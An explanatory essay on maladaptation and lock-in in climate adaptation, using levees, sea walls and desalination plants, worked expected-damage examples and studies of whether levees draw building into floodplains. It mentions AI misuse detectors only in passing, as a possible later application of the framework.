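# Maladaptation and lock-in: when climate defences backfire, and what this means for defences against AI

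## What do adaptation, maladaptation and lock-in mean?

Climate researchers call a protective measure maladaptation when it ends up raising risk, either for the people it was meant to protect or for others. The usual example is a levee, an earth bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. Suppose a town that floods about every ten years builds one. The small floods stop, the land near the river becomes worth building on, and over thirty years the town spreads across it. Then a flood rises above the bank and reaches ten times as many houses as it would have before, many of them belonging to people who have never seen a flood. By then the town cannot do without the levee, because most of its houses stand on land that only the levee keeps dry. Researchers call that kind of dependence lock-in. They developed these terms for floods, coasts and heat, but one can ask the same questions of any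 defence that people come to rely on, including AI systems meant to catch the misuse of other AI systems.

Building a levee is a form of adaptation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines adaptation as adjusting to the actual or expected climate to limit the harm or benefit from the change. Mitigation addresses the cause of the warming rather than its effects on people. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2022) defines it as reducing greenhouse gas emissions or enhancing the sinks that absorb them.

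American flood agencies use "mitigation" for measures that a climate researcher would call adaptation, such as raising a house, so an American "flood mitigation" project usually has nothing to do with emissions. *Hazard Mitigation Assistance*, a web page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), applies "hazard mitigation" to any action that reduces long-term risk to people and property from natural disasters, such as buying out homes, raising houses and building safe rooms. FEMA's training course, *Introduction to Hazard Mitigation*, extends the term to earthquakes, which nobody can reduce at the source. A 2023 copy of FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Assistance Grants* page uses the term in the same way.

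### Risk, and what a levee does to it

A levee can lower risk and raise it at the same time because risk has several parts. The common shorthand is a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the damaging event or trend, here the flood. Exposure means the people and property that the flood can reach, and vulnerability means how badly they suffer when it does, including how well they cope afterwards. If any one of these is zero, there is no risk. A flood across an empty marsh, for example, harms no people or property. *Summary for Policymakers* (Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the short official digest of the IPCC's report on climate impacts, describes "dynamic interactions" among the three parts instead of multiplying them. This wording is more careful, because changing one part can change the others. The levee lowers the hazard by making floods in the town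 rarer. But if the dry land attracts builders, exposure goes up, and if residents stop keeping their valuables upstairs and forget the way to high ground, vulnerability goes up too.

Flood engineers describe a flood by its return period, the inverse of its yearly probability. A 100-year flood is one that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year. Two such floods can come in successive years, and someone who lives beside the river for 30 years has a 26% chance of experiencing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). These figures assume a stable climate. *Cities and Settlements by the Sea* (Glavovic, Dawson and colleagues, 2022) projects that extreme sea levels that were historically rare will occur every year by 2100. A sea wall that keeps out the 100-year flood today will then offer a much lower standard of protection, even if the wall itself has not changed.

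Expected annual damage (EAD) is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. A 10% chance each year of losing $5 million, for example, comes to $500,000 a year. Real rivers produce floods of every size, so the full calculation is an integral, EAD = ∫ D(p) dp, where D(p) is the damage from the flood that the river has probability p of exceeding in a year. The simple version is enough for the levee town. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the town starts with 100 houses and that any flood that gets in does the same damage to each.

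| | Yearly chance of a flood in the town | Houses in reach | Damage per house | Loss in one flood | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10% | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Levee just finished | 1% | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Thirty years later | 1% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $1 million |

The yearly chance of a flood fell to a tenth of what it was and stayed there. But the number of houses then grew tenfold and the damage a flood would do to each one doubled, so the town's expected yearly damage doubled. Each of the original hundred households is still safer than before, because its expected loss fell from $5,000 a year to $1,000. Whether the levee "raised risk" depends on whether one measures risk per house or for the whole town, and people can argue about a real levee without resolving anything if they are measuring differently.

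Even when the levee is new, the town still faces the remaining $50,000 a year. This is residual risk, the risk that remains with a defence in place. Most of it comes from floods larger than the design standard, which is the size of flood the levee was designed to stop.

Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a homeowner might not raise the ground floor because a public fund will pay for repairs. This differs from false security, in which people misjudge the danger. The homeowner understands the danger, whereas a neighbour who believes that the levee cannot fail does not. *'Maladaptation'* (Hood, 2022), an article for the news agency AFP, quotes the IPCC on hard defences that create "an illusion of no risk", which describes the neighbour's mistake. An accurate flood map might change the neighbour's mind, but it would not change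 the homeowner's incentives.

### Working definitions

Maladaptation can be defined as an adaptation measure that unintentionally raises risk, for those it was meant to protect or for others, now or later. The comparison should be with what would have happened without the measure. Suppose the levee town would have grown to 1,000 houses anyway. Without the levee, at the old damage of $50,000 per house, it would lose an average of $5 million a year, so the $1 million it faces behind the levee is a great improvement. But if the 900 new houses were built because of the levee, the same $1 million is double the original risk. Whether the levee was maladaptive therefore depends on whether it caused the new houses to be built, which only evidence from real floodplains can settle.

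A before-and-after comparison can mislead for a similar reason. *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?* (Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren, 2025), a review of 86 publications, defines maladaptation relative to the conditions before the decision. On a coast where the sea is rising, risk may be higher thirty years after a sea wall is built than it was the day before, even if the wall has helped throughout.

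The definition excludes measures that merely fail to work, since they leave risk roughly where it was. It also excludes residual risk. Higuera Roa and colleagues point out that harm beyond the limits of adaptation is unavoidable and should not count against a measure. If a town builds a levee for the 100-year flood and a 300-year flood overtops it, that alone does not make the levee maladaptive. The reason to call it maladaptive would be that people built houses behind it that they would not have built otherwise.

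A measure can backfire by increasing the hazard, exposure or vulnerability. In the levee town, exposure and vulnerability rise. The climate scientist Friederike Otto gave Hood an example in which the hazard rises: a dam that protects one small area but makes flooding worse along the rest of the river. A measure can also create another kind of risk. Higuera Roa and colleagues mention that artificial wetlands built to control floods can introduce mosquito-borne and other vector-borne diseases.

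The IPCC's definition is wider. In the 2022 *Glossary*, maladaptive actions are those that may lead to increased risk of adverse climate-related outcomes, including through higher emissions, increased or shifted vulnerability, more inequitable outcomes and diminished welfare. Hood reports a case from Ghana that shows the difference. Sea walls in front of a fishing village near the Volta estuary stopped the erosion so well that a property developer, working with the local government, took over the land for luxury beach chalets, and the villagers lost their homes. Kwame Owusu-Daaku, who studied the case, calls it "maladaptation opportunism". It easily counts as maladaptation under the IPCC's definition. Under the tighter definition, it counts only if the villagers ended up in more danger than before. That is likely enough for people who have lost their land, but a researcher would have to show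 it. The eviction is just as unjust under either definition, but separating injustice from risk keeps readers from mistaking evidence about who gained from a wall for evidence about flooding.

Lock-in is a state in which past investment makes it costly or politically impossible to change course. The *Glossary* defines it more broadly, as a situation in which a system's history determines or constrains its future development, and lists institutions and behavioural norms alongside infrastructure. It pairs lock-in with path dependence, the general situation in which earlier decisions constrain later options. Every decision rules out some options, and lock-in is the severe case in which very few remain, as in a town that has built a thousand houses behind a levee.

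The levee town suffers from both maladaptation and lock-in, but either can occur without the other. A city below sea level is locked in because it cannot take down its dykes. If it raises them as the sea rises, maintains them well and controls new building, it may still face no more risk than if it had never built them. A farmer who stacks sandbags along a field and diverts floodwater onto the farm next door has raised the neighbour's risk, which is maladaptation, but is not locked in, because the farmer can clear the sandbags away the following week.

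Not everyone separates lock-in from maladaptation. *Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010), a heavily cited editorial, counts path dependence as one of five ways in which a measure can be maladaptive, because large engineering works reduce the options available later. That loss of flexibility matters, but it causes harm only if circumstances change in a way that the locked-in defence handles badly. Finding out whether a sea wall has put people in danger also takes different evidence from finding out whether the town could ever remove it.

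### How the word changed, 1993 to 2022

Barnett and O'Neill trace the early use of "maladaptation" in climate research to a Canadian task-force report that Smit edited in 1993 and to a 1997 article by Burton, which described policies and practices as maladaptive if they increase vulnerability. The IPCC's 2001 report took up the same idea, defining maladaptation as "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead". A fuller IPCC wording, reproduced in the online glossary CIPedia under *Maladaptation*, also covers any change in natural or human systems that inadvertently makes them more vulnerable to the climate. Read literally, this includes a housing estate built on a floodplain by people who did not consider the climate. The IPCC's next report, in 2007, did not define the term.

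Barnett and O'Neill narrowed maladaptation to action taken "ostensibly to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change" that harms *other* systems, sectors or social groups. This covers a dam that floods the villages downstream, but seems to exclude a levee that endangers the town that built it. Later definitions included harm to the protected group and added other kinds of harm. The IPCC's 2018 definition, quoted in the *Maladaptation* entry of the construction-industry wiki Designing Buildings, already included higher emissions, greater vulnerability and lower welfare, and the 2022 version added shifted vulnerability and inequitable outcomes. Higuera Roa and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was still no universally accepted definition. Their own is broader still, covering risks unrelated to climate and counting inaction as a decision that can be maladaptive.

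By 2022 the IPCC was treating maladaptation and lock-in together. Pörtner and colleagues report growing evidence of maladaptation across many sectors and regions since the previous assessment, and warn that it can lock societies into vulnerability, exposure and risks that are "difficult and expensive to change". Their example is sea walls, which work well at first but over decades can produce lock-in and leave more people and property exposed, unless they are part of a long-term adaptive plan.

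Others tend to drop the "unless" when they repeat the warning. Hood's article reports the IPCC as warning, without any condition, that sea walls and other flood barriers "create long-term lock-in of vulnerability, exposure and risks". The same words appear in the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, the longer synthesis behind the summary for policymakers, but there they apply to "inappropriate responses to climate change" in general. When it discusses sea walls in particular, it describes the levee mechanism, in which reliance on hard protection can lead to denser development behind it, which compounds the risk and locks in the exposure of people and assets.

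The IPCC's confidence that hard protection can cause lock-in varies between its statements. Pörtner and colleagues attach high confidence to the sentence about sea walls, while Glavovic and colleagues, in the chapter on coastal cities, give medium confidence to a similar claim that hard protection can lock people and assets into risk. These ratings grade the evidence and expert agreement behind a statement, not how often the outcome occurs. The IPCC can therefore have high confidence that sea walls *can* lock in exposure even if most of them never do. The *Technical Summary* reports maladaptive outcomes for about a third of the water-related adaptations assessed. But that figure combines harms that have happened with harms that researchers expect, and it covers measures as different as rainwater harvesting and changes in crop varieties, so it cannot be used to estimate how many sea walls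 or levees backfire.

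## How do researchers tell a maladaptation from a defence that merely failed?

A levee that leaks from its first day is a failed adaptation, but it is a maladaptation only if it leaves people in more danger than they would have been in without it. This test is hard to apply because researchers disagree about which harms count and what to compare a measure with.

Higuera Roa and colleagues describe a further category, "simulated adaptation", for measures that give people a false sense of security without reducing their vulnerability. Such measures may not stay harmless for long. Suppose a town buys flood gates that do not seal. If residents know this and still carry their furniture upstairs when the river rises, they have lost only the price of the gates. But residents who trust the gates and leave their furniture downstairs will lose more in the next flood than they would have without any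 gates. The gates are equally useless in both cases, so researchers could not tell which had happened from an engineer's report on the gates and would have to find out what the residents did.

The price of the gates also blurs the distinction. If it used up money that would have bought working pumps, the residents are worse off than they could have been, and by that comparison almost any expensive failure is maladaptive. Some accounts do not separate maladaptation from failure. In *The Politics of Maladaptation*, Glover and Granberg (2021) set out how the climate literature treats maladaptation, and they list failing to achieve the intended effect alongside increasing vulnerability.

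### What the typologies sort by

Barnett and O'Neill proposed five types of maladaptation in 2010. Some are harms, such as higher emissions, and others are processes that may lead to harm, such as a weaker incentive to adapt. A measure can also count as maladaptive because of its cost alone, even if it puts no one in more danger.

Juhola, Glaas and colleagues (2016), in *Redefining maladaptation*, instead classify maladaptations by who becomes more vulnerable. They restrict the term to deliberate adaptation measures, so a housing estate carelessly built on a floodplain does not count. Higuera Roa and colleagues use two lists, one for where the extra risk falls and one for how it arises.

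| Typology | What it sorts by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and O'Neill | Harms and processes | Higher emissions; a disproportionate burden on the most vulnerable; high opportunity cost; less incentive to adapt; path dependence |
| Juhola and colleagues | Who becomes more vulnerable | Rebounding vulnerability (the intended beneficiaries); shifting vulnerability (others); eroded sustainable development (society as a whole, indirectly) |
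| Higuera Roa and colleagues, four forms | Where the risk lands | Reinforced (the target group); transferred (others); propagated (both, or the whole system); induced (new threats, or damage to other social goals) |
| Higuera Roa and colleagues, five mechanisms | How the risk grows | More exposure; more sensitivity; less capacity to adapt; a likelier or more severe hazard; new risks |

The first four mechanisms follow the risk formula, with vulnerability split into how badly a hazard hurts people and how well they can respond. The two lists are useful together because each combination calls for different evidence. In the levee town, the levee reinforces risk by increasing exposure, so a researcher would count houses. A dam that floods the villages downstream transfers risk by worsening the hazard, so a researcher would measure water levels there.

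Higuera Roa and colleagues also separate causes of maladaptation inside a project from those outside it. Around the Mediterranean, planners reforested land to cope with droughts and floods. People then moved away from the countryside, and the abandoned forests became highly combustible, raising the risk of wildfire. Someone reviewing only the planting plan could easily have missed this risk.

### A scale instead of two boxes

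Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, place measures on a continuum from maladaptation to successful adaptation rather than sorting them into good and bad. They do so because the same kind of measure can help in one place and do harm in another, and its effects can change over time.

They scored 24 types of measure on six criteria, drawing on a database of 2,032 articles about adaptation around the world. Three criteria concern effects on wider systems: ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, and "transformational potential", meaning whether the measure leads to broad social change. The other three concern effects on low-income people, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. They scored each case study on the criteria it had information for, using a scale of 1 (harmful), 2 (neutral), 3 (smaller benefit) and 4 (larger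 benefit). They then averaged the cases for each type of measure and averaged the criteria with equal weights, leaving out any criterion without data.

The overall average was 2.3, slightly better than neutral. Changes to diets and food waste scored highest, at 3.2. Hard coastal protection, such as sea walls, scored lowest, at 1.0. Reckien and colleagues report that it disrupts the movement of sediment to neighbouring communities, favours wealthy areas, causes emissions and mostly keeps places as they are. Insurance scored 1.4, because it often excludes poor and marginalised people and helps everyone else carry on as before. That category includes health and crop insurance, so the score is a poor guide to flood insurance. Strategic retreat from the coast scored about 2.2, consistent with the article's average of 1.6 for its three coastal options. Retreat scored no higher partly because some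 programmes left marginalised groups worse off, for example by failing to relocate a whole community.

None of the six criteria covers whether a wall keeps the water out, so the 1.0 doesn't show that sea walls make floods more dangerous for the people behind them. Reckien and colleagues say that users could add criteria for other climate hazards, such as floods, or for risks to neighbouring communities. The criterion for social change also puts small, incremental change at the bad end of the scale, so a wall can score badly for doing what its builders wanted. A wall that scored 1 on that criterion and a neutral 2 on the other five would average 1.8 (11 ÷ 6), which is on the maladaptive side, even if it prevented every flood.

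Averaging such scores also has problems. Reckien and colleagues acknowledge that the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3, that the published cases may be a biased sample, and that many measures lack data on emissions and equity. They also write that no option sits at either end of the continuum, although 1.0 is the lowest possible score. The ranking seems most useful as a summary of the side effects researchers have reported, and a measure's place in it is not permanent. Carbon Brief's *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that insurance could move towards the successful end if its effects on equity and ecosystems were addressed.

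### Compared with what?

Barnett and O'Neill judge a measure relative to its alternatives. When the sea is rising, this can give the opposite verdict to the before-and-after comparison in Higuera Roa and colleagues' 2025 definition. Suppose a seaside town has the same number of houses throughout and faces these expected annual damages (the figures are invented):

| Situation | Expected annual damage |
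|---|---|
| Before the decision | $1 million |
| Thirty years later, with no measure | $6 million |
| Thirty years later, with a sea wall | $2 million |
| Thirty years later, with raised houses instead | $1.5 million |

The wall looks maladaptive compared with conditions before the decision, because the expected damage has doubled. It is a success compared with doing nothing, because it avoids two thirds of the damage. Compared with raising the houses, it is the worse of two useful measures. The before-and-after comparison can also make a bad measure look good. If a river's climate became drier, a levee that had drawn people into danger might seem harmless because big floods had become rarer.

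The 2025 definition refers to the "unintended effects of an adaptation decision", so one could defend it by saying that it counts only the change the wall caused, not the rise of the sea. But measuring that change requires an estimate of what would have happened without the wall, and the conditions before the decision then no longer matter.

The earlier baseline has the advantage of letting inaction count as maladaptive. A town that does nothing can be worse off than it used to be, even though it cannot be worse off than if it had done nothing. Comparing the alternatives also covers this case, since doing nothing in the example costs the town $4 million a year more than building the wall.

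Higuera Roa and colleagues add that a decision is not maladaptive if it is the least harmful course available. Jones (2015) gives the reasoning in *Why we need to rethink 'maladaptation'*. In some places every viable strategy may leave people at greater risk from the future climate, and it seems wrong to condemn the best of them.

The exemption applies to the sea wall only if nothing better is available. In the example, raising the houses would have been better, so the wall still counts as maladaptive, even though it prevents $4 million of damage a year. The exemption therefore solves the problem with the definition only for the best option, not for others that also help.

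Exempting the least harmful available option from the label "maladaptation" can hide harm. If the best available wall pushes floodwater into the next village, the villagers there are in more danger, but researchers would not call the wall a maladaptation. The result also depends on who lists the options, since a government that refuses to consider raising houses can make its wall the least harmful choice by default.

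It would be clearer to ask separately whether the measure raised anyone's risk compared with having no measure, and whether a better option was available. A wall can be the best option and still endanger the neighbours, in which case someone should count the extra danger as a drawback of the wall and perhaps compensate them for it.

### Two desalination plants

Barnett and O'Neill applied their five types of maladaptation to Melbourne's response to drought. When they wrote in 2009, the city had received below-average rainfall every year since October 1996, and its reservoirs had averaged less than 30% full since March 2008. The state government had announced a desalination plant at Wonthaggi, to produce up to 150 billion litres of fresh water a year, and a pipeline to bring in another 75 billion litres from northern Victoria. Barnett and O'Neill concluded that the projects showed all five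 types.

Barnett and O'Neill argued that running the plant would emit over 900,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year. Supporters said new renewable power would make it carbon neutral, but Barnett and O'Neill replied that this power could have reduced existing emissions instead. The two projects would cost at least A$4.25 billion, and the water company expected to recover this by raising water prices by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013, which would hit poorer households hardest. Recycled wastewater could have supplied 42% more water at 60% of the cost. Many households had already installed rainwater tanks or taken to shorter showers, and Barnett and O'Neill expected the projects to undermine these efforts by shifting responsibility to the government. The investment would also leave the city with fewer options later.

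The cost figures, if right, are good reason to think the plant was a bad purchase, but they don't show that it made anyone more likely to run out of water. It should have made Melbourne less likely to, because a desalination plant works in a drought, when rainwater tanks run dry. The stronger evidence for maladaptation concerns other people. The pipeline would reduce flows in the Murray River, which was already under severe stress, and higher bills would leave poor households with less money to cope with anything else. The loss of water-saving habits was a prediction that researchers could test against later records of household water use.

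Finding all five types is also weaker evidence of maladaptation than it seems, because the list has no thresholds. Most large public works use energy, tie up capital and cost money that poor households help to pay. Juhola and colleagues argue that an analysis needs thresholds and clear limits on the area and period it covers. Without thresholds, it is hard to say how large a rise in water bills would count as maladaptation.

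Barnett and O'Neill illustrate path dependence with a desalination plant that Santa Barbara, California, built in 1990 for US$34 million. They reported in 2009 that the city had never used it because rainfall had been ample. The city called the plant an "insurance policy", but Barnett and O'Neill thought it more likely that the city kept it because it had already spent the money.

Nineteen idle years are weak evidence that building the plant was a mistake. If a city builds a plant for a kind of drought that has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, it has a 38% chance of going 19 years without one (0.95¹⁹). Similarly, a household that pays for fire insurance and never has a fire has not necessarily made a mistake. The city should keep the plant if doing so costs less than the losses the plant can be expected to prevent. The original $34 million should not affect that decision, because the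 city cannot get it back.

Both verdicts date from October 2009, before Melbourne's plant had supplied any water, so neither can be used to judge the plants today. Judging them now would require figures on how much water each plant has supplied in dry years since then and at what cost, and on whether Melbourne's households kept saving water.

### Who judges, and when?

The label "maladaptive" is uncertain if the next drought may overturn it. Glover and Granberg identify three obstacles to judging whether a measure is maladaptive: its effects may arrive late, data on important variables may be missing, and policies keep changing in the meantime. *Beyond maladaptation* (Bertana, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes how people in South East Asian farming communities often migrate in response to drought, which helps them cope but can later leave their villages short of labour and skills. Outsiders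 can also condemn a measure too quickly. Barnett and O'Neill cite detailed studies which found that herders' movement during droughts is a rational and long-established way of sustaining a livelihood, although observers have frequently classified it as maladaptive.

Bertana and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on adaptation projects in several countries. One described a project in Bangladesh that dug out canals to store more fresh water. Local elites took control of the canals, which threatened farmers' access to water, until the project helped the community demand them back. Someone who measured only the stored water would have judged the canals a success even while the elites controlled them.

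The interviewees were scathing about how projects are evaluated. One said that a budget of $3,000 might pay for one consultant to fly to the capital and speak to a few people over two days. Another, who worked with a funding agency, said of claims that a project had made people resilient that "you're basically just making it up". The interviews suggest that many official evaluations of adaptation projects deserve little trust, although interviews with 22 people, all in English, cannot show how common the problem is.

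*When climate justice goes wrong*, which discusses adaptation in western Nepal, argues that maladaptation can come from the plan itself as well as from its unfair delivery. The plan may rest on too narrow an idea of what adaptation is for and whom it should serve.

Some of these disagreements become manageable if researchers specify the group, date and comparison that a verdict refers to. Evidence can settle whether the canals stored more water but left poor farmers with less access to it than before. Deciding whether the gain was worth the loss requires a value judgement, even if researchers average scores on a four-point scale.

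### Screening a measure before building it

Planners can look for likely harm while they can still change the design, even if researchers cannot agree on a final verdict. Jones argues that identifying processes that could lead to maladaptation is more useful than evaluating the outcome at some arbitrary point far in the future. Barnett and O'Neill likewise offered their five types as questions for policymakers to ask before committing money.

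Higuera Roa and colleagues propose a fuller procedure and illustrate it with a hypothetical coastal defence on an island:

1. Planners map everything connected to the project, including people and places it does not aim to protect. On the island, currents and sediment link the defence to coral reefs, mangroves, dunes, neighbouring islands, fishing and tourism.
2. They list the possible harms and when each would appear. Construction would affect the reefs and fishers first, and the finished defence would later affect tourism, mangroves and dunes.
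3. They look for the causes of those harms, such as short-term funding, political pressure for quick results or a design that ignores local livelihoods.
4. They decide whether the design is maladaptive by comparing risks before and after the project and by comparing the alternatives, including doing nothing.
5. If it is maladaptive, they change the design and repeat the analysis. The island's planners restore dunes and mangroves, and later switch to permeable walls with artificial reefs, which disturb the sediment less.

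The fourth step is better than the definition it comes with because it compares the alternatives directly. Planners must still decide which harms are "slight" and which are "significant". The island is hypothetical, so the example shows how the procedure works but not that it prevents harm.

How much screening helps also depends on what people know. Glover and Granberg distinguish three kinds of harm: those nobody foresees, those outsiders foresee but the planners do not, and those the planners know about and conceal. Screening should help most when outsiders foresee a harm the planners have missed, provided the planners ask them. It can do little about harms nobody foresees, and planners who are concealing a harm can leave it off the list.

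The island example has a gap of this kind. It covers the effects on sediment, fish and tourists, but not whether the newly protected land would attract more building, which is how the levee town got into trouble.

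## Do levees draw building into floodplains?

The idea that flood protection attracts building goes back to the American geographer Gilbert White. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a dissertation finished in 1942, White (1945) wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man". He argued that floods had changed little in most American river basins, and that losses were high because people had moved into their path. He did not oppose levees, and one of his examples of people living sensibly with floods was New Orleans, where citizens carried on business behind a levee while the river stood high above their streets. But he thought engineers too often asked only whether a floodplain should have protection, and ignored other ways of living with the river. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees for the federal government, credits him in a pamphlet with showing that levees and dams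 can increase flood damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them.

The argument is that a levee makes floods rarer, so people come to think of the land as safe. Buyers then pay more for it, governments relax the building rules, and developers put up more houses. These steps do not all depend on one another, since a developer who knows exactly how risky the land is will still build more if it sells for more or if the rules get looser.

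Bradt and Aldy (2023) estimate that protection by an Army Corps levee is worth about 2.8% of a home's value. *The Value of Levee Protection to Commercial Properties* reports that in St. Louis County, Missouri, commercial properties behind a 500-year levee sold at no statistically significant discount compared with properties outside the floodplain. A 500-year flood has about a 6% chance of coming at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.998³⁰), so buyers may have treated a small risk as zero, or the risk may have been too small to show up in the prices.

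FEMA maps the 100-year floodplain as a high-risk zone. Builders there must put the lowest floor of a new house above the expected flood level, and owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. FEMA can also accredit a levee, which means certifying that it meets the agency's standard. Vinnakota (2023) explains that accreditation changes the flood zones behind the levee, which changes the price of insurance and whether owners must buy it. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, estimate that having to raise a house adds 25% to its construction cost in Florida. A levee that takes land out of the high-risk zone can therefore make building much cheaper, even for a developer who knows the land could still flood.

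### Why counting new houses is not enough

In 1993, floodwater up to 15 feet deep covered more than 1,000 acres of farmland around Chesterfield, near St. Louis. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment, a campaign group, reports that a $275 million shopping mall now stands there behind a 500-year levee. Davidson's *How Quickly We Forget*, a law journal note written before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, put new development on land flooded in 1993 at more than $2.2 billion in the St. Louis region alone.

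These figures don't show how much of the building the levees caused, because towns often build levees where they already expect to grow. In CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016), Nicholas Pinter, an earth scientist at the University of California, Davis, said that the purpose of the levees around Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento, was to encourage construction. If developers wanted to build in Natomas because Sacramento was spreading in that direction, some of the houses might have gone up without a levee, perhaps on raised foundations.

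A count of new buildings can also make a levee look harmless. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), Ding, Lin and colleagues give examples of levees that were followed by little new building. Some protected farmland, and others protected floodplains that were already full of buildings. They also found that regions with weak population growth and frequent floods tend to rely more on levees. In a shrinking town, a levee might keep people on the floodplain who would otherwise have left, and a count of new buildings would miss this.

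Researchers therefore need to compare land behind a levee with similar land that has none. Suppose that builders put up 10 houses a year on a stretch of floodplain before it had a levee and 24 a year afterwards, while building on similar land without a levee rose from 10 houses a year to 15. Building behind the levee rose by 140%, but it would probably have reached 15 houses a year anyway, so the levee's effect is the rise from 15 to 24, or 60%. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that building would have grown at the same rate in both places without the levee. If the town built its levee because a motorway was coming, that assumption is false, and a researcher would attribute to the levee houses that were built because of the motorway.

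### Leveed land compared with other land

Ding and colleagues made a comparison of this kind across the contiguous United States, using a national levee database and decades of annual land-cover maps. They aligned the levees by year of construction, added up the urban area behind them, and measured how fast it expanded before and after construction. The rate of urban expansion rose by 62% behind the levees and by 29% in the surrounding counties. If both areas had been expanding by 100 acres a year beforehand, they would have expanded by 162 and 129 acres a year afterwards. Urban expansion behind the levees was therefore about a quarter faster than it would have been if it had sped up only as much as in the counties.

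A county is a rough comparison because it includes hills and suburbs far from any river, and flat land near a river might have attracted more building even without a levee. The averages also hide a lot of variation. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, a post about the research, shows some counties where urban growth slowed after the levee and others where it followed no smooth trend. Ding and colleagues interpret the 62% as a clear change in how people perceived the risk, but land-cover maps only record where people built, and higher prices or looser rules would produce the same pattern.

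Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared new housing in areas that gained a levee with new housing in areas that had no levee protection. They used a Poisson regression, a statistical model suited to counts such as the number of houses built in a year. They included fixed effects to account for lasting differences between places, such as some land having always grown quickly. They found that new levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. In a separate analysis, the effects shrank over time but were still present decades later. This is better evidence than a comparison with the county, but fixed effects cannot correct for places where growth was about to speed up anyway when the levee arrived.

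Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, a University of Colorado doctoral thesis, used tax records of homes in eight American cities, including Sacramento and Tulsa. He compared levee-protected homes with homes that had no levee or stood outside the floodplain, before and after the levees were built. Levees were associated with a rise in the value of homes exposed to flooding. That value can rise because existing houses become more expensive, so it is a less direct measure of building than a count of new homes. He also concluded that accrediting a levee left households more vulnerable because it removed the requirement to buy flood insurance.

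All three studies suggest that levees attract building, though their estimates differ or measure different things. The studies may overstate how much building levees add overall. If a levee persuades a developer to build a house behind it instead of on the comparison land, the leveed area has one more house than it would have had without the levee, and the comparison area has one fewer. The gap between them grows by two, but the region's total is unchanged. If the developer would otherwise have built on a floodplain with no levee, the move makes the residents safer.

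### How much building would make a levee backfire?

Suppose Georgic and Klaiber are right that a levee increases the rate of building by half. The levee town from earlier grew from 100 houses to 1,000 over thirty years. Without the levee, builders would have added 600 houses instead of 900, and the town would have 700. Whether the levee raised the town's risk depends on how much it reduced the chance of a flood, as these invented figures show.

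| After thirty years | Houses | Damage per house | Loss in one flood | Expected annual damage if the levee cut the yearly chance from 10% to 1% | Expected annual damage if it cut the chance from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the levee | 700 | $50,000 | $35 million | $3.5 million | $700,000 |
| With the levee | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |

With these numbers, the loss in one flood is about 2.9 times larger with the levee than without it, so the levee must make floods about 2.9 times rarer to break even. A levee that makes floods ten times rarer is still a large improvement, even though it attracted 300 extra houses, but one that only halves the chance of a flood makes the town worse off.

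Most of that larger loss comes from the doubled damage per house rather than from the extra houses. If each house still lost $50,000, the town's expected damage with the weaker levee would be $500,000 a year, less than the $700,000 without a levee. So an effect on building of the size that Georgic and Klaiber found would often be too small to make a levee backfire unless something else also got worse, such as the depth of the floods that get through or how well residents prepare for them.

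Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) make a related criticism in *When risk reduction backfires*, a review of 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025. The studies cover the levee effect and the safe development paradox, a broader term that also includes measures such as insurance. The reviewers report that 69.6% of the studies presented conclusive evidence of the effect, while 5.4% found it absent or mitigated. But 42.9% of the studies, and 68.8% of those from 2024 and 2025, looked only at exposure. The reviewers argue that more people or buildings behind a defence cannot by themselves confirm the effect, because residents may also have become better prepared.

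By that standard the figure of 69.6% is too high. It amounts to 39 studies, which leaves 17 that did not confirm the effect. Since 24 studies measured only exposure, at least 7 of them must be among the 39 counted as confirming it. The source is a conference abstract, so it does not list the studies or explain how the reviewers graded them. The percentages are also shares of studies rather than of levees, and researchers probably prefer to study places where a lot of building has happened, so the review does not show that 70% of levees backfire.

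Fusinato and colleagues' objection matters less if the question is only whether levees attract building. Exposure is the right measure for that, provided there is a good comparison group. But counting houses doesn't show whether the levee leaves people in more danger.

### When the line on the map acts like a levee

An official flood map might attract building in a similar way, by making the land just outside the high-risk zone look safe. In *How We Classify Flood Risk*, an NC State press release, the researcher Georgina Sanchez explains that people on the "safe" side of the line don't have to buy flood insurance or meet the strict building standards. Living there is therefore cheaper, and still close to the water.

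Sanchez and colleagues compared FEMA's maps of more than 2,300 counties with maps of developed land. By 2019, about 24% of all developed land, or 89,080 square kilometres, lay within 250 metres of the floodplain's outer edge. They project that about 22% of new development between 2020 and 2060, or another 6,900 square kilometres, will also be in this strip. The projected area varied considerably between runs of their simulation, with a standard deviation of 2,842 square kilometres.

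Many Americans live just outside the line, but these figures are weak evidence that the line attracted them. About 15% of the land in the strip was developed in 2019, compared with 14% in the next 250 metres out. The strip's developed area grew by 18% between 2001 and 2019, similar to the 17–20% growth across all the zones outside the floodplain. People built towns beside rivers long before anyone drew flood maps, and in mountain valleys the flat land near a river may be the only place to build.

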